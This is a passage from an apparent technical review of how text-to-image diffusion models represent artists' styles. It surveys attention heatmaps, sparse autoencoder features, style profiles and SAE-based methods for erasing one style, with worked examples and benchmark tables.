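Suppose "cow" covers 30 squares of a picture and the artist's name covers 40, with 10 in common. The IoU is 10/60, or about 0.17, and subtracting it from a baseline of 0.45 gives a Δ of 0.28. If they share 28 squares instead, the IoU is 28/42, or about 0.67, and a baseline of 0.60 gives a Δ of −0.07. A positive Δ means that subject and style overlap less than other pairs of words do.

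On average they did. These are the five highest and five lowest averages for artists and for movements:

| Artist | Δ | Movement | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dürer | 0.35 | New Realism | 0.39 |
| Sargent | 0.33 | Rococo | 0.38 |
| Dalí | 0.29 | Minimalism | 0.35 |
| Konchalovsky | 0.29 | Ukiyo-e | 0.35 |
| Monet | 0.27 | Art Nouveau | 0.34 |
| Kustodiev | 0.15 | Impressionism | 0.21 |
| Pissarro | 0.14 | Cubism | 0.13 |
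| Van Gogh | 0.12 | Abstract Expressionism | 0.11 |
| Kirchner | 0.09 | Expressionism | 0.09 |
| Rembrandt | −0.07 | Baroque | 0.07 |

Ferrara and colleagues report that figurative movements score higher than abstract ones. The table only partly supports this, since figurative Baroque painting comes last and abstract Minimalism is near the top. Scores also vary a lot between prompts for the same artist. Rembrandt's have a standard deviation of 0.17, so many Rembrandt prompts must have a positive Δ.

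A high Δ isn't clearly a sign that the model has captured style, either. Ferrara and colleagues treat separate regions as a sign that the model distinguishes style from content, but Van Gogh's brushwork should cover the cow as well as the field behind it. If an artist's name affects only the background, the model has arguably applied the style less successfully than if the name affected the whole image.

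The individual pictures are more revealing than the averages. When prompted with "a cow with Rembrandt style", SD-XL generated a cow wearing clothes, and the heatmap for "Rembrandt" covered the clothing. When the researchers requested a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, the picture also included a female figure. The researchers hadn't requested clothes or a woman, but these artists usually painted them, and the model evidently produced them as part of the style.

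Training does little to prevent this. Most pictures captioned with Rembrandt's name show people in costume, so associating the name with costume helps a model predict those pictures, just as associating it with dark backgrounds and warm light does. The same problem arose in the first section, where the supposed style direction for the author who wrote about the sea mostly represented the sea as a subject.

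Ferrara and colleagues also use subject matter to explain why Rembrandt's scores turn positive when the subject is a person. They suggest that his many self-portraits make his name attend to faces and human forms. But that should increase the name's overlap with "person" and push Δ down. Perhaps the name attends mainly to the face and "person" mainly to the body, though we can't tell from the averages.

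This leakage also affects how we should read the localisation results. Replacing "in the style of Rembrandt" with "a painting" at a few layers would probably remove the cow's clothes as well as the brushwork, so a score that compares the picture with Rembrandt's name could fall for either reason. To locate style alone, researchers could generate pictures of subjects the artist never painted, discard any with stray costumes or figures, and check at which layers replacing the name changes the handling of paint and light.

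### High attention does not mean high importance

The heatmaps show where attention goes, but intervention studies give good reason to doubt that these places matter most. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) found the tokens that received the most attention at each step in Stable Diffusion 3 and blocked attention to them. Across 553 prompts, the images matched their prompts as well as before.

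However, blocking the most attended tokens changed the images' appearance about six times as much as blocking the same number of random tokens. The most attended tokens seem unnecessary for objects and their arrangement. They might still matter for style, which is largely a matter of appearance, but the experiment leaves this open because its prompts did not ask for artists.

FLUX gives a similar result. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing three of its most attended tokens throughout generation lowered its score on a test of objects, counts and colours only from 67.1 to 64.8. But removing the most attended token from Infinity-2B, which builds a picture from coarse to fine instead of removing noise, lowered the score from 64.6 to 11.4. A highly attended token can therefore matter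 a great deal or very little, and finding out which requires an intervention.

In some recent models, the prompt's own words may not be the main source of meaning after the first block. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Qwen-Image, an Alibaba model that wraps each prompt in five fixed tokens from a chat format. On short prompts, the picture's regions attend to these tokens about four times as much as to the words of the prompt. At first the tokens carry almost no information about the request, and the typical picture hardly changed when the researchers replaced them with an average over 100 other prompts.

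Interventions by Li, Li and colleagues indicate that the prompt's meaning passes into the picture in the first block. The format tokens get it from the picture in the second block, and later blocks get it mainly from the format tokens. The heads that attend most to the prompt contribute surprisingly little. In the late denoising steps, the researchers removed the quarter of all heads that attend most to the prompt, and accuracy fell by only 1.4 points.

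They tested whether the right object appears, and an artist's name might affect the image by a different route. If the route is the same, a block could give the name a lot of attention without adding anything new to the picture. Zarei and colleagues' score could then overstate that block's importance, so their check with a neutral prompt is better evidence than the ranking.

### One layer for many artists

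A successful intervention shows only where the name takes effect. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same layers control the styles of Van Gogh and Monet. In SD-XL, the layers that control style also control facts about who holds office. Such layers could be a general entry point, applying the same key and value matrices to every name, while the differences between artists come entirely from the text encoder.

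Basu, Rezaei and colleagues ranked the 1,280 neurons in the controlling layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by how differently each one responds to prompts with and without a particular artist's style. Switching off the top 50 or 100 removed styles such as Van Gogh's. Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but also made the images worse, perhaps because the same neurons help produce other things.

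The comparison has the same weakness as StyleVector's comparison between a person and a chatbot. Prompts for Van Gogh differ from prompts without a style partly because they call for a painting, so the top neurons might respond to any painter. Ranking the neurons by the difference between Van Gogh and Monet prompts would remove most of what the two painters share.

Layers may also be too coarse a unit. *Where and How to Perturb* (2025) reports that some individual attention heads reliably enforce a style trait, although the images they produce alone are poor. The effective heads are spread across layers and vary with the style. An artist's style could therefore depend on a combination of small parts in many layers, and other artists' styles could use the same parts in different combinations.

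## Does each artist have features of their own in an image model?

An image model might represent Monet's style with a single feature that is active for almost no other artist, or with a style profile that shares many features with Renoir's but at different strengths.

Profiles can describe many artists with a few shared features. If 20 features can each take three strengths, they allow 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations, far more than there are painters. A dedicated feature uses a direction for one person, which might be worthwhile only for someone like Van Gogh, whose pictures appear throughout the training data.

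Ablation should distinguish dedicated artist features from shared ones. Switching off a dedicated Monet feature should remove Monet's style without affecting Renoir's, whereas switching off a shared brushwork feature should only weaken both styles. A model could also use a mix, with dedicated features for a few famous artists and combinations of shared features for everyone else.

### The style block in SDXL Turbo

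Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of SD-XL that needs only one to four denoising steps. The prompt enters its UNet through eleven blocks of attention layers. The researchers chose the four blocks with the most effect on the picture and trained a separate SAE with 5,120 features on each. An SAE decomposes what its block adds at each of 16 × 16 positions, so a feature can be active in one corner of the picture and inactive in another.

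The four blocks seem to have different roles. An early one sets the composition, a later one adds local detail, and the last, up.0.1, adds colour, texture and style. The middle block's role is unclear. When the researchers gave the model an empty prompt and activated one up.0.1 feature everywhere, the image usually looked like a sheet of texture. Features in this block also act locally, since turning one up or down changed the picture three to five times as much where it was already active as where it was not. An artist's style covers the whole canvas, so it would need features that are active at nearly every position.

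To test editing, Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench. Each test has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the style, and the model draws both pictures from the same noise. The researchers then score each feature j by its share of the total activity in the two runs:

```
score_j = s_j(source) / Σ s(source) − s_j(target) / Σ s(target)
```

A feature that makes up 6% of the activity in the source picture and 1% in the target scores 0.05, the difference between the two shares. A style edit adds the highest-scoring features to the run that generates the target picture and subtracts the lowest-scoring ones. A good edit makes the target picture match the source's prompt and otherwise changes it as little as possible.

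Style was one of nine categories and had 47 examples. More of the features selected for style came from up.0.1 than from any other block. SAE features gave better edits than single neurons or copying the raw activations in every category except deleting objects. But some of these edits changed as many as 160 features at once, so they can't show whether any single feature represents a style.

The main analysis reports no feature for a named artist. This is weak evidence that none exists, because nobody looked for one in the style block, the most likely place. GPT-4o's labels were usable only for the composition block, where they include "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles".

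### Anime and watercolour in FLUX

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, studied FLUX.1, mostly at layer 18, with dictionaries of up to 64,000 features. They found a feature for anime style, but again none for a named artist in the main analysis. Adding the anime feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not the one for "A person". The feature only partly passes the causal test, since a style feature should work on new subjects.

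The team also tried a second kind of dictionary, ITDA, whose entries are actual activations from the training data instead of learned directions. The two kinds scored about the same on interpretability, but ITDA features mostly encoded colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often encoded objects such as hats and faces. The choice of dictionary would therefore affect which components of a style someone found in the same layer.

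Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced how a watercolour feature at layer 11 of FLUX depends on earlier features. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, making it possible to calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to a later one. The watercolour feature drew on five stylistic components from earlier layers, including features for clouds and steam, for bright multicoloured images, and for words such as "pastel-colored" and "light haze". None of its sources represented the depicted object.

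Turning down all five components for the prompt "a cat, watercolor painting" made the cat look more realistic. Turning them up gave looser washes and spills of colour, but the image still showed a cat. Mazur and colleagues offer this case only as an illustration. They had inspected roughly 2,000 features in an exploratory search, and left the watercolour case out of the blind ratings used for other interventions.

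If the tracing is right, one network can contain both a dedicated feature for a style and a profile across shared features. Watercolour has its own feature at layer 11, built from shared features at layers 6 to 10. A Monet feature could arise the same way, and whether a researcher found it or the shared features behind it would depend on the layer they examined.

### Monet and Van Gogh in one dictionary

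The most direct evidence on named painters comes from SD-XL. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained a single dictionary of 10,240 features for all 50 denoising steps and the same four blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied. They tested five styles: Monet, Van Gogh, ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints), watercolour and cyberpunk. For each, they compared prompts with and without the style and ranked the features using a score from SAeUron, a removal method covered in the next section. They then subtracted the highest-ranked features while the model generated new pictures.

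Subtracting ten features per block suppressed most of the objects tested but only weakened the styles. Subtracting 50 per block generally weakened the styles further, but none disappeared completely. If Monet's style had one dedicated feature per block, subtracting ten should have been enough to remove it.

The choice of features may be part of the difficulty. When Lei and Yao generated pictures from the same prompts they had used for the ranking, the Monet pictures turned neutral and Van Gogh's characteristic patterns mostly vanished. The ranking evidently fits those prompts better than others. The ranking also varies with the random noise. For eight objects, rankings from different noise had an average overlap of 0.525 (shared features divided by all features in either list), which for lists of ten means about seven in common. The method also discards any feature active on more than 90%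 of ordinary prompts, which can remove features that a scene-wide style needs, as happened with cyberpunk.

A style that is spread over many features may still share none of them with other artists' styles. SAEs often split one concept into several near-duplicate features, so Monet could have 50 features that are all his own. Comparing Monet's list of features with Van Gogh's would help to settle this. Lei and Yao report an overlap for animals, where one feature ranks near the top for cats, dogs and horses, but they don't report one for painters.

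Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *D-Scope* that single features can suppress styles in diffusion transformers. This does not establish that each artist has features of their own, because the best single feature for a style may also contribute to other styles. For example, suppressing a feature for thick, curving strokes would weaken the style of Van Gogh and of anyone else who painted that way.

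Researchers can also train a single shift for an artist. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) describes a small network that learns a "global style offset" for a specific artist and adds it at the narrowest point of the UNet. The network computes the offset from the current activation, so the offset isn't a fixed direction. Because training created the offset, it doesn't show that the model already had a unit for that artist.

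### Style as what persists across an artist's works

To build style profiles, *LouvreSAE* (Panda, Fein and colleagues, 2025) defines an artist's style as the part of a model's representation that persists across the artist's works while the subjects vary. This works only if the reference pictures have varied subjects. If every Degas in the set showed a dancer, ballet would count as part of Degas's style.

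Their generator is Kandinsky 2.2, which works in two stages. The first produces a CLIP image embedding, a single list of 1,280 numbers that summarises the whole picture, and the second turns that embedding into an image by diffusion. The researchers trained their SAE on these embeddings, using 5.15 million images:

| Collection | Images |
|---|---|
| LAION Art | 1,566,090 |
| LAION-5B (general web images) | 1,500,000 |
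| StyleBreeder (AI-generated art) | 1,126,400 |
| ImageNet (photographs of objects) | 880,640 |
| WikiArt | 81,444 |

The chosen version has 20,480 features, called concepts, and uses about 32 of them for each picture. It accounts for 73% of the variance in the embeddings, and about 20% of its features are never active. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each feature using the twelve images that activate it most and pictures of a plain white sphere steered towards that feature. The sphere helps separate texture from subject matter, because a brushwork feature should change the sphere's surface without adding an object. The labels include "Chiaroscuro", "Flat Design", "Aerial Perspective" and "Cross-stitch".

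To build a profile, Panda and colleagues encode a set of reference works by one artist and keep the features that recur:

```
V_j = S × (mean strength of feature j in the works where it is active)
      if feature j is active in at least a share P of the works
V_j = 0 otherwise
```

They set the threshold P to 0.6 and the multiplier S to 5. To apply the style to a photograph, they decode the profile into a shift of the embedding and add it to the photograph's own embedding, with a further multiplier α of 2:

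```
Δ = W_dec V
E_steered = E_photo + αΔ
```

### A small profile by hand

Suppose the reference set has five paintings and the dictionary has three features.

| Painting | Thick brushwork | Warm palette | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The thick brushwork feature is active in four of the five paintings, a share of 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.6. Its mean strength where active is 3.0/4 = 0.75, and multiplying by 5 gives an entry of 3.75. The warm palette feature is active in two paintings, a share of 0.4, so its entry is 0. The river feature is active in three paintings, a share of 0.6, which just meets the threshold. Its mean strength where active is 2.4/3 = 0.8, which gives an entry of 4.0. The profile is (3.75, 0, 4.0).

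Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, with brushwork pointing along (1, 0) and rivers along (0, 1). The shift Δ is (3.75, 4.0), and doubling it gives (7.5, 8.0). A photograph of a kitchen would move slightly further towards rivers than towards thick brushwork.

Replacing painting 4 with a portrait would fix this, because the river's share would fall to 0.4. But more varied references don't help if a single feature represents both style and subject. Panda and colleagues point out that impressionist brushwork occurs mostly in pictures of landscapes, gardens and parks, so they expect the SAE's features to mix the two. The threshold can't separate them, because it only keeps or drops whole features.

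As Panda and colleagues raised the threshold P from 0.4 to 0.8, both of their style scores got steadily worse, although a stricter threshold should leave a purer style. Perhaps an artist's habits vary between works, so a trait found in 40% of them still matters. Or the scores may reward subject matter. One of them measures how well a picture matches the caption "A painting in [Artist Name] signature style", and including a river might well improve the match for Monet.

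### Cézanne, Renoir and the ArtBench10 tests

Panda and colleagues compared the profiles of Paul Cézanne and Pierre-Auguste Renoir, whom they treat as Impressionists with similar styles. The profiles share some features at different strengths, such as thick brushwork, which is stronger in Cézanne's. Each profile also contains features that the other lacks.

We would expect this result if the model represents artists as profiles of features, but the method can only return profiles. If the dictionary contained a feature for Renoir alone, it would appear as one more entry in his profile. The features found in only one of the two profiles are the natural candidates for artist-specific features, but the researchers don't say whether any of them is limited to one painter across the whole collection. Comparing the profiles of two halves of Cézanne's works would also help show how much profiles differ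 by chance.

A larger test used artists from the ArtBench10 collection with at least 50 pictures each. The team built each artist's profile from 40 pictures and kept 10 for testing. They compared LouvreSAE with three existing style-transfer methods and with FeatureLab, an older SAE for the same embedding. The style loss below compares Gram matrices, following Gatys and colleagues, and lower is better. The two CLIP scores measure the match with the artist's name and with the photograph's subject, and higher is better.

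| Method | Generator | Style loss (×10⁻⁵) | CLIP style | CLIP content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-LoRA | SD-XL | 16.3 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| InstantStyle | SD-XL | 2.48 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| StyleShot | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3.74 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| FeatureLab SAE | Kandinsky 2.2 | 2.18 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| LouvreSAE | Kandinsky 2.2 | 1.73 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

LouvreSAE has the best style scores, but InstantStyle and StyleShot score better on preserving the photograph's content. LouvreSAE is also quick, taking about 6 seconds to build a profile and 29 to generate a picture. The first three methods run on other generators, so some of the differences may not be due to how each method represents style.

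FeatureLab is a fairer comparison because it uses the same generator as LouvreSAE. LouvreSAE beats it on both style scores, which suggests that training on art helps. But the two SAEs also differ in size and design, and about 65% of FeatureLab's 163,000 features are never active. The paper also doesn't include a plain difference of average embeddings as a baseline, though in AxBench that method steered language models better than SAE features did. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the sparse profile improves the transfer or only makes it easier to read and adjust.

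The profiles also describe CLIP more than they describe the generator. CLIP learned from captions, and captions of paintings often name the painter. Panda and colleagues chose CLIP's embedding because they could encode any reference picture directly, whereas getting UNet activations for an existing picture requires optimisation or inversion. Their results show that Kandinsky's second stage responds to a shift in the embedding it receives, but not how the layers inside that stage represent Cézanne.

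### What art historians made of a model's concepts

A language model's labels don't show whether an expert would recognise the features. In *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) had six art historians judge concepts from Qwen3 and LLaVA-1.5, two models that take images as input and answer in text. Neither model generates art, and the study covers movements such as Rococo and Cubism, not individual artists.

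The researchers cut each picture into 16 patches and asked the model which of five styles each patch belonged to. They recorded the activation as the model produced the name of the style. With the activations as the columns of a table Z, they then looked for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

```
Z ≈ UV,  with every entry of V ≥ 0
```

The columns of U are the concepts, and V gives the strength of each concept in each patch. A penalty keeps most strengths near zero, much as in an SAE. The historians assessed 128 of these patch concepts.

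A linear probe could predict Qwen3's answer from the concept strengths with up to 95% accuracy. To test for a causal link, the team blurred the four patches whose concepts the probe tied most closely to the picture's style. In every setting, this lowered the probability of the correct style more than blurring four random patches did, and nearly all the differences were statistically significant. This shows that the model relies on those patches, but not that the concepts are the reason, because blurring also removes everything else in the patches.

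Three historians rated each concept for coherence on a scale of 1 to 5, and 93 of the 128 (73%) received a majority score of 3 or more. In a second study, the historians saw 50 works with a mixture of associated and random concepts, without knowing which were which. They judged 29% of the associated concepts irrelevant to the model's answer, compared with over 90% of the random ones. The six historians belonged to the research team, so the blinded second study is more convincing.

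They also found that the model relied on subject matter more than they would. For example, it strongly associated a concept for trees and forests with Romanticism. The clothes on the Rembrandt cow are another example of subject matter leaking into style.

One concept in Limpijankit and colleagues' study comes close to being a feature for a single artist. Its strongest patches are mostly black-and-white prints, particularly Gustave Doré's illustrations for Dante's *Divine Comedy*, so someone who looked only at those patches might call it a Doré feature. But the model also used it for very different pictures, to label Dante Gabriel Rossetti's colour painting *The Garland* as Romantic and to mislabel a Northern Renaissance painting as Baroque.

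### How the dictionary affects the answer

In the same study, the results depended heavily on the unit of analysis. When the researchers decomposed whole pictures into 32 concepts, the largest group was concepts that simply marked a particular style. When they used patches, most concepts stood for some element of form or content, and few were tied mainly to one style. Styles therefore look like dedicated features in the first decomposition but like combinations of shared concepts in the second.

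Training data probably matter just as much. LouvreSAE uses about 32 of its 20,480 features per picture, so the average feature is active on 0.16% of the training images, or about 8,000 pictures. A painter with 500 pictures in the collection falls far short of this, although Van Gogh might reach it through reproductions on the web. With 81,920 features, the average falls to about 2,000 pictures, and dedicated features for individual artists become more plausible. Korznikov and colleagues' finding that SAEs mostly recover common features also suggests that an artist's frequency in the training data matters.

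Panda and colleagues found that larger dictionaries capture finer textures, but with more redundancy. However, they sorted and checked only the 1,000 features with the highest average activation, because the rarer ones often looked like noise. A feature for one minor painter would be rare, so they could easily have left it out.

A large dictionary can also produce an artist feature that the network doesn't use as a unit. Suppose a painter's works always combine three traits, each with strength 1, whose directions are at right angles to each other. An SAE with a separate feature for each trait has a sparsity penalty of 3λ. A single feature pointing along the sum of the three directions reconstructs the same activation with strength √3, so its penalty is about 1.73λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature if the dictionary has room for it, even if the network's later layers respond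 to each trait separately. To find out whether the network uses the combined feature as a unit, researchers would have to switch it off and check whether the three traits disappear only from this painter's pictures.

Even two dictionaries of the same size can give different results. Panda and colleagues trained two dictionaries, each with 20,480 features, that differed only in learning rate. Both explained almost exactly the same variance, but one scored 675 and the other 158 on the researchers' measure of how many independent directions a dictionary uses.

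Xu and colleagues saw this on a larger scale with 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers. At one layer, every SAE had 18,432 features, but the number active on at least 64 of 10,000 test pictures ranged from 373 to 18,298, depending on the type of SAE and how the researchers scaled its inputs. Their search tool ignores features active on fewer than 64 pictures, so it would miss a feature that responds only to one painter's style unless at least 64 of the test pictures happened to look like that painter's work.

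## Can one artist's style be removed without harming the rest?

Some artists object to image models that imitate them, so developers want to be able to remove a single style from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning or concept erasure. Removal also serves as the ablation test described in the previous section, because a style with its own features should be removable without harming other styles or any subject the model can draw. If other styles get worse, they may share features with the removed one, or the deletion method may have been too crude.

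### The UnlearnCanvas benchmark

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, introduced a widely used benchmark for this. They collected 400 photographs, 20 for each of 20 subjects such as dogs, towers and waterfalls, and used the online service Fotor to restyle every photograph in 60 styles. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results and trained classifiers to recognise a picture's style and subject. After a method removes a style, the classifiers give three scores:

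- style removed: the share of pictures requested in the removed style that the classifier no longer assigns to it
- other styles kept: the share of pictures in the remaining styles that it still assigns correctly
- subjects kept: the share of pictures whose subject it still recognises

An average of the three can mislead. A method that does nothing scores about 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages 67%.

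Every photograph appears in every style, so style is not tied to subject, as it would be for an author who always wrote about the sea. The styles are also easy to tell apart. The classifier recognises 98% of them in generated pictures, compared with 56.7% for a similar classifier trained on real paintings from WikiArt.

The same design is the benchmark's main limit. One service applied every style to the same photographs, so a style here is closer to a photo filter than to a painter's body of work. Of the 50 styles in the tests below, only Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh are named artists. The others include Cartoon, Bricks and Ink Art. Even the Van Gogh pictures are restyled photographs, so a method doesn't have to separate his brushwork from the subjects he liked to paint in order to remove that style.

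### How SAeUron removes a style

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, remove styles with an SAE and leave the image model's weights alone. The method has three steps:

1. They took 80 prompts for each subject from Zhang and colleagues, who had used them to train another removal method, and ran each prompt plain and in all 50 styles, which makes 81,600 prompts. They recorded the activations of one cross-attention block at every denoising step and trained an SAE with 20,480 features on them, without labels. The block is in the part of the UNet where LocoGen also located style.
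2. They scored every feature for every style at each step, using 20 prompts per style.
3. While the model draws a new picture, they reverse the highest-scoring feature, decode, and add back the SAE's reconstruction error.

The score is nearly the same as the one that Surkov and colleagues used to choose features for editing, but it compares pictures of one style with pictures of all the others. For styles, Cywiński and Deja set the threshold so high that only one feature passes at each step, although it can be a different feature at different steps. They then change that feature's strength f wherever it is above its overall average. With m for the feature's average strength in pictures of the style at that step, the new strength is:

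```
f_new = γ × m × f,   with γ = −1
```

Suppose the feature averages 0.5 in pictures of the style and has a strength of 0.8 at one position. Its new strength is −1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4. Ablation would set the strength to 0, so SAeUron goes further and pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

The table compares the result with three older methods. ESD fine-tunes the model to steer away from the named style, and SalUn fine-tunes only the weights that matter most for that style. UCE recalculates the cross-attention matrices in one step, much as LocoEdit does.

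| Method | Style removed (%) | Other styles kept (%) | Subjects kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.58 | 80.97 | 93.96 |
| UCE | 98.40 | 60.22 | 47.71 |
| SalUn | 86.26 | 90.39 | 95.08 |
| SAeUron | 96.76 | 98.70 | 98.10 |

UCE removes the style but also ruins about 40% of pictures in other styles and more than half of the subjects. SAeUron does hardly any such damage. Its features can also be used to add a style, even when the model generates pictures from an empty prompt.

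The evidence that the features capture style across the whole picture is less convincing. Cywiński and Deja report that the features are active in the background but not on the object, and take this as a sign of precision. But a painter's style should show in the object too, as with the cow of Rembrandt.

SAeUron removes a style using surprisingly few features, only one at a time. When Lei and Yao subtracted 50 features per block in SD-XL, Monet's style weakened but did not disappear. The difference may be due to how common the styles are. Each UnlearnCanvas style appears in one in 51 of SAeUron's training prompts, or about 2%. The average feature in SAeUron's dictionary is active at only 0.16% of positions, since 32 of the 20,480 features are active at a time. A style that common easily gets its own feature, whereas Monet is rare in ordinary training data.

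### Styles that the SAE had never seen

In an appendix to the same paper, Cywiński and Deja tested the method without that advantage. They trained a new SAE on a random half of the 50 styles and then tried to remove all 50. The image model was unchanged and could still draw every style.

| Styles to remove | Style removed (%) | Other styles kept (%) | Subjects kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seen by the SAE | 99.76 | 99.23 | 98.48 |
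| 25 unseen by the SAE | 51.00 | 67.38 | 98.36 |

The three scores for unseen styles average 72%, only slightly better than doing nothing, though Cywiński and Deja present the 51% as a sign that SAEs generalise to new styles.

Retention of other styles fell to 67%, which is more informative because it implies that the features chosen for unseen styles are also active in many pictures of other styles. SAeUron changes an activation only where the chosen feature is stronger than its average, so it can harm another style only if pictures in that style activate the same feature.

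Suppose the dictionary has one feature for wavy strokes and another for muted colours, but none for an unseen style that combines the two. Reversing the wavy-stroke feature removes about half of that style. It also damages every other style with wavy strokes, but a dog remains recognisable. These effects match all three scores.

Suppressing a style by reversing its feature probably makes the damage worse. Reversing a shared feature pushes a picture past neutral, which could turn a small overlap between two styles into a wrong classification. Repeating the test with the feature set to zero would show how much of the loss comes from the reversal.

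But features shared in the dictionary may not be shared in the image model. The image model learned all 50 styles in the same way, and only the SAE's training differed between the two halves. The image model may represent the styles missing from the SAE's training as distinctly as the others, in directions that the SAE did not learn. The test therefore shows that whether a style has its own feature depends partly on what the SAE was trained on, as the results on dictionary size in the previous section also suggested.

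### Training for cleaner separation

Two methods from 2026 use labels to make an SAE separate its concepts. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained SAE and assigns each style and each subject to its highest-scoring feature. It then continues training with an extra reward for strong activity in that feature whenever the prompt names the concept. Another term discourages style features from correlating with subject features. To remove a concept, the method reverses the single feature assigned to it.

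Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, let a concept use several features but train the overall pattern to be distinctive. Their method is called SAEParate. For a picture i, a second picture j of the same concept, and all other pictures k in the batch, it adds this term to the loss:

```
−log [ exp(u_i·u_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(u_i·u_k / τ) ]
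```

Here u is a picture's list of feature strengths, scaled to length 1, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences. Suppose τ is 0.5, picture j has a similarity of 0.9 to picture i, and the only other picture, in a different style, has a similarity of 0.8. The loss is about 0.60. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.18. SAEParate also gives the encoder an extra layer so it can draw finer distinctions.

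The table first gives results for an SAE trained on all the styles, then for one trained on half of them and used to remove styles it had not seen. The figures for SAeUron with all styles come from the later papers and differ slightly from the original ones.

| Method | Style removed (%) | Other styles kept (%) | Unseen style removed (%) | Other styles kept, unseen test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
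| SAeUron | 95.80 | 99.10 | 51.00 | 67.38 |
| SAEmnesia | 96.60 | 98.67 | 53.07 | 69.93 |
| SAEParate | 99.60 | 99.24 | 72.60 | 68.49 |

When training includes all the styles, there is little left to improve. For unseen styles, SAEParate removes considerably more than the other two but does about the same damage to other styles. Some of the gain may come from a stronger intervention, since its multiplier in this test was −1, ten times as strong as in its main style tests.

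Kim and colleagues also report that SAEParate keeps far more subjects than SAeUron when they combine the seen and unseen halves (97.40% against 80.74%). The 80.74% looks wrong, because SAeUron scored above 98% on each half, and a combined score should fall between the scores for the two halves.

A harder test is to remove one combination, such as dogs in the Cartoon style. The model should still draw flowers in that style and dogs in other styles.

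| Method | Combination removed (%) | Same style, other subjects kept (%) | Same subject, other styles kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.00 | 16.98 | 75.84 |
| SAEmnesia | 81.00 | 59.58 | 11.18 |
| SAEParate | 94.11 | 93.49 | 91.66 |

When asked to remove dogs in the Cartoon style, SAeUron mostly removes the Cartoon style from everything, whereas SAEmnesia mostly removes dogs. Neither method was designed for combinations, and Kim and colleagues had to adapt SAEmnesia for the test. SAEParate removes Cartoon-style dogs while keeping dogs in other styles and other subjects in the Cartoon style.

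SAEParate is clearly better at erasure, but we learn less about the image model from its success. We would expect SAeUron to fail if the model draws a cartoon dog by combining a general Cartoon style with a general dog, and that would itself be a kind of separability. SAEParate is trained with labels that reward a distinct pattern for every combination of style and object, and its larger encoder can compute that pattern from the separate style and object. A distinct pattern in the SAE therefore doesn't show that the model stores cartoon dogs separately.

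In the most relevant test for painters with similar styles, Kim and colleagues tried to remove golden retrievers while keeping 13 other dog breeds. SAeUron removed 75% of the retrievers but kept only 33% of the pictures of other breeds. SAEParate removed all the retrievers but, even with training aimed at this distinction, kept only 77% of the other pictures. Removing Monet's style while keeping Renoir's could well be as difficult.

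SAEmnesia separates style features from subject features but does nothing to separate one style from another, and Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar concepts still interfere. They assigned features to 70 concepts and doubt that one feature per concept would stay reliable with 20,000 or more.

### Side effects that the three scores miss

The classifiers can recognise a dog in a badly damaged picture. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to check for visual defects after a subject was removed. It found them in 57% of SAeUron's pictures and 49.8% of SAEmnesia's, compared with 2% without intervention. The model probably undercounted the defects. On a sample of 150 pictures, human judges found defects in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's, while the model found them in only 39.5%.

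The cause seems to be the strong negative push, which takes activations outside the range the image model normally produces. At a typical strength, about half of SAeUron's altered activations had abnormal lengths. This supports the suspicion that crude suppression causes some of the damage that might otherwise be attributed to shared features.

The study covers only subjects, and removing a style probably does less damage. SAeUron's multipliers for subjects average about −21 in the comparison by Cassano and colleagues, whereas −1 was enough for styles. The later study's remedy also suits subjects better, because it uses the SAE only to find the object, then overwrites those positions with activations from elsewhere in the same picture. If a style covers the whole canvas, there are no style-free activations to copy.

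These methods have had little testing on other image models. On SDXL Turbo, an ordinary SAE removed only 13.92% of subjects. SAEmnesia removed 63.63% but kept 45.15% of the other subjects. These scores are rough because the classifiers used for scoring were trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures. *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) tested the removal of nudity, gore and brands from models that build a picture token by token.

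### Losing the stars with Van Gogh

UnlearnCanvas gives every style the same subjects, so it can't show whether removing a painter's style also removes the things he often painted. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, looked for this loss in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which learned Van Gogh's style from ordinary web images. Van Gogh's name is associated with stars, so after removing his style they prompted the model for pictures of stars.

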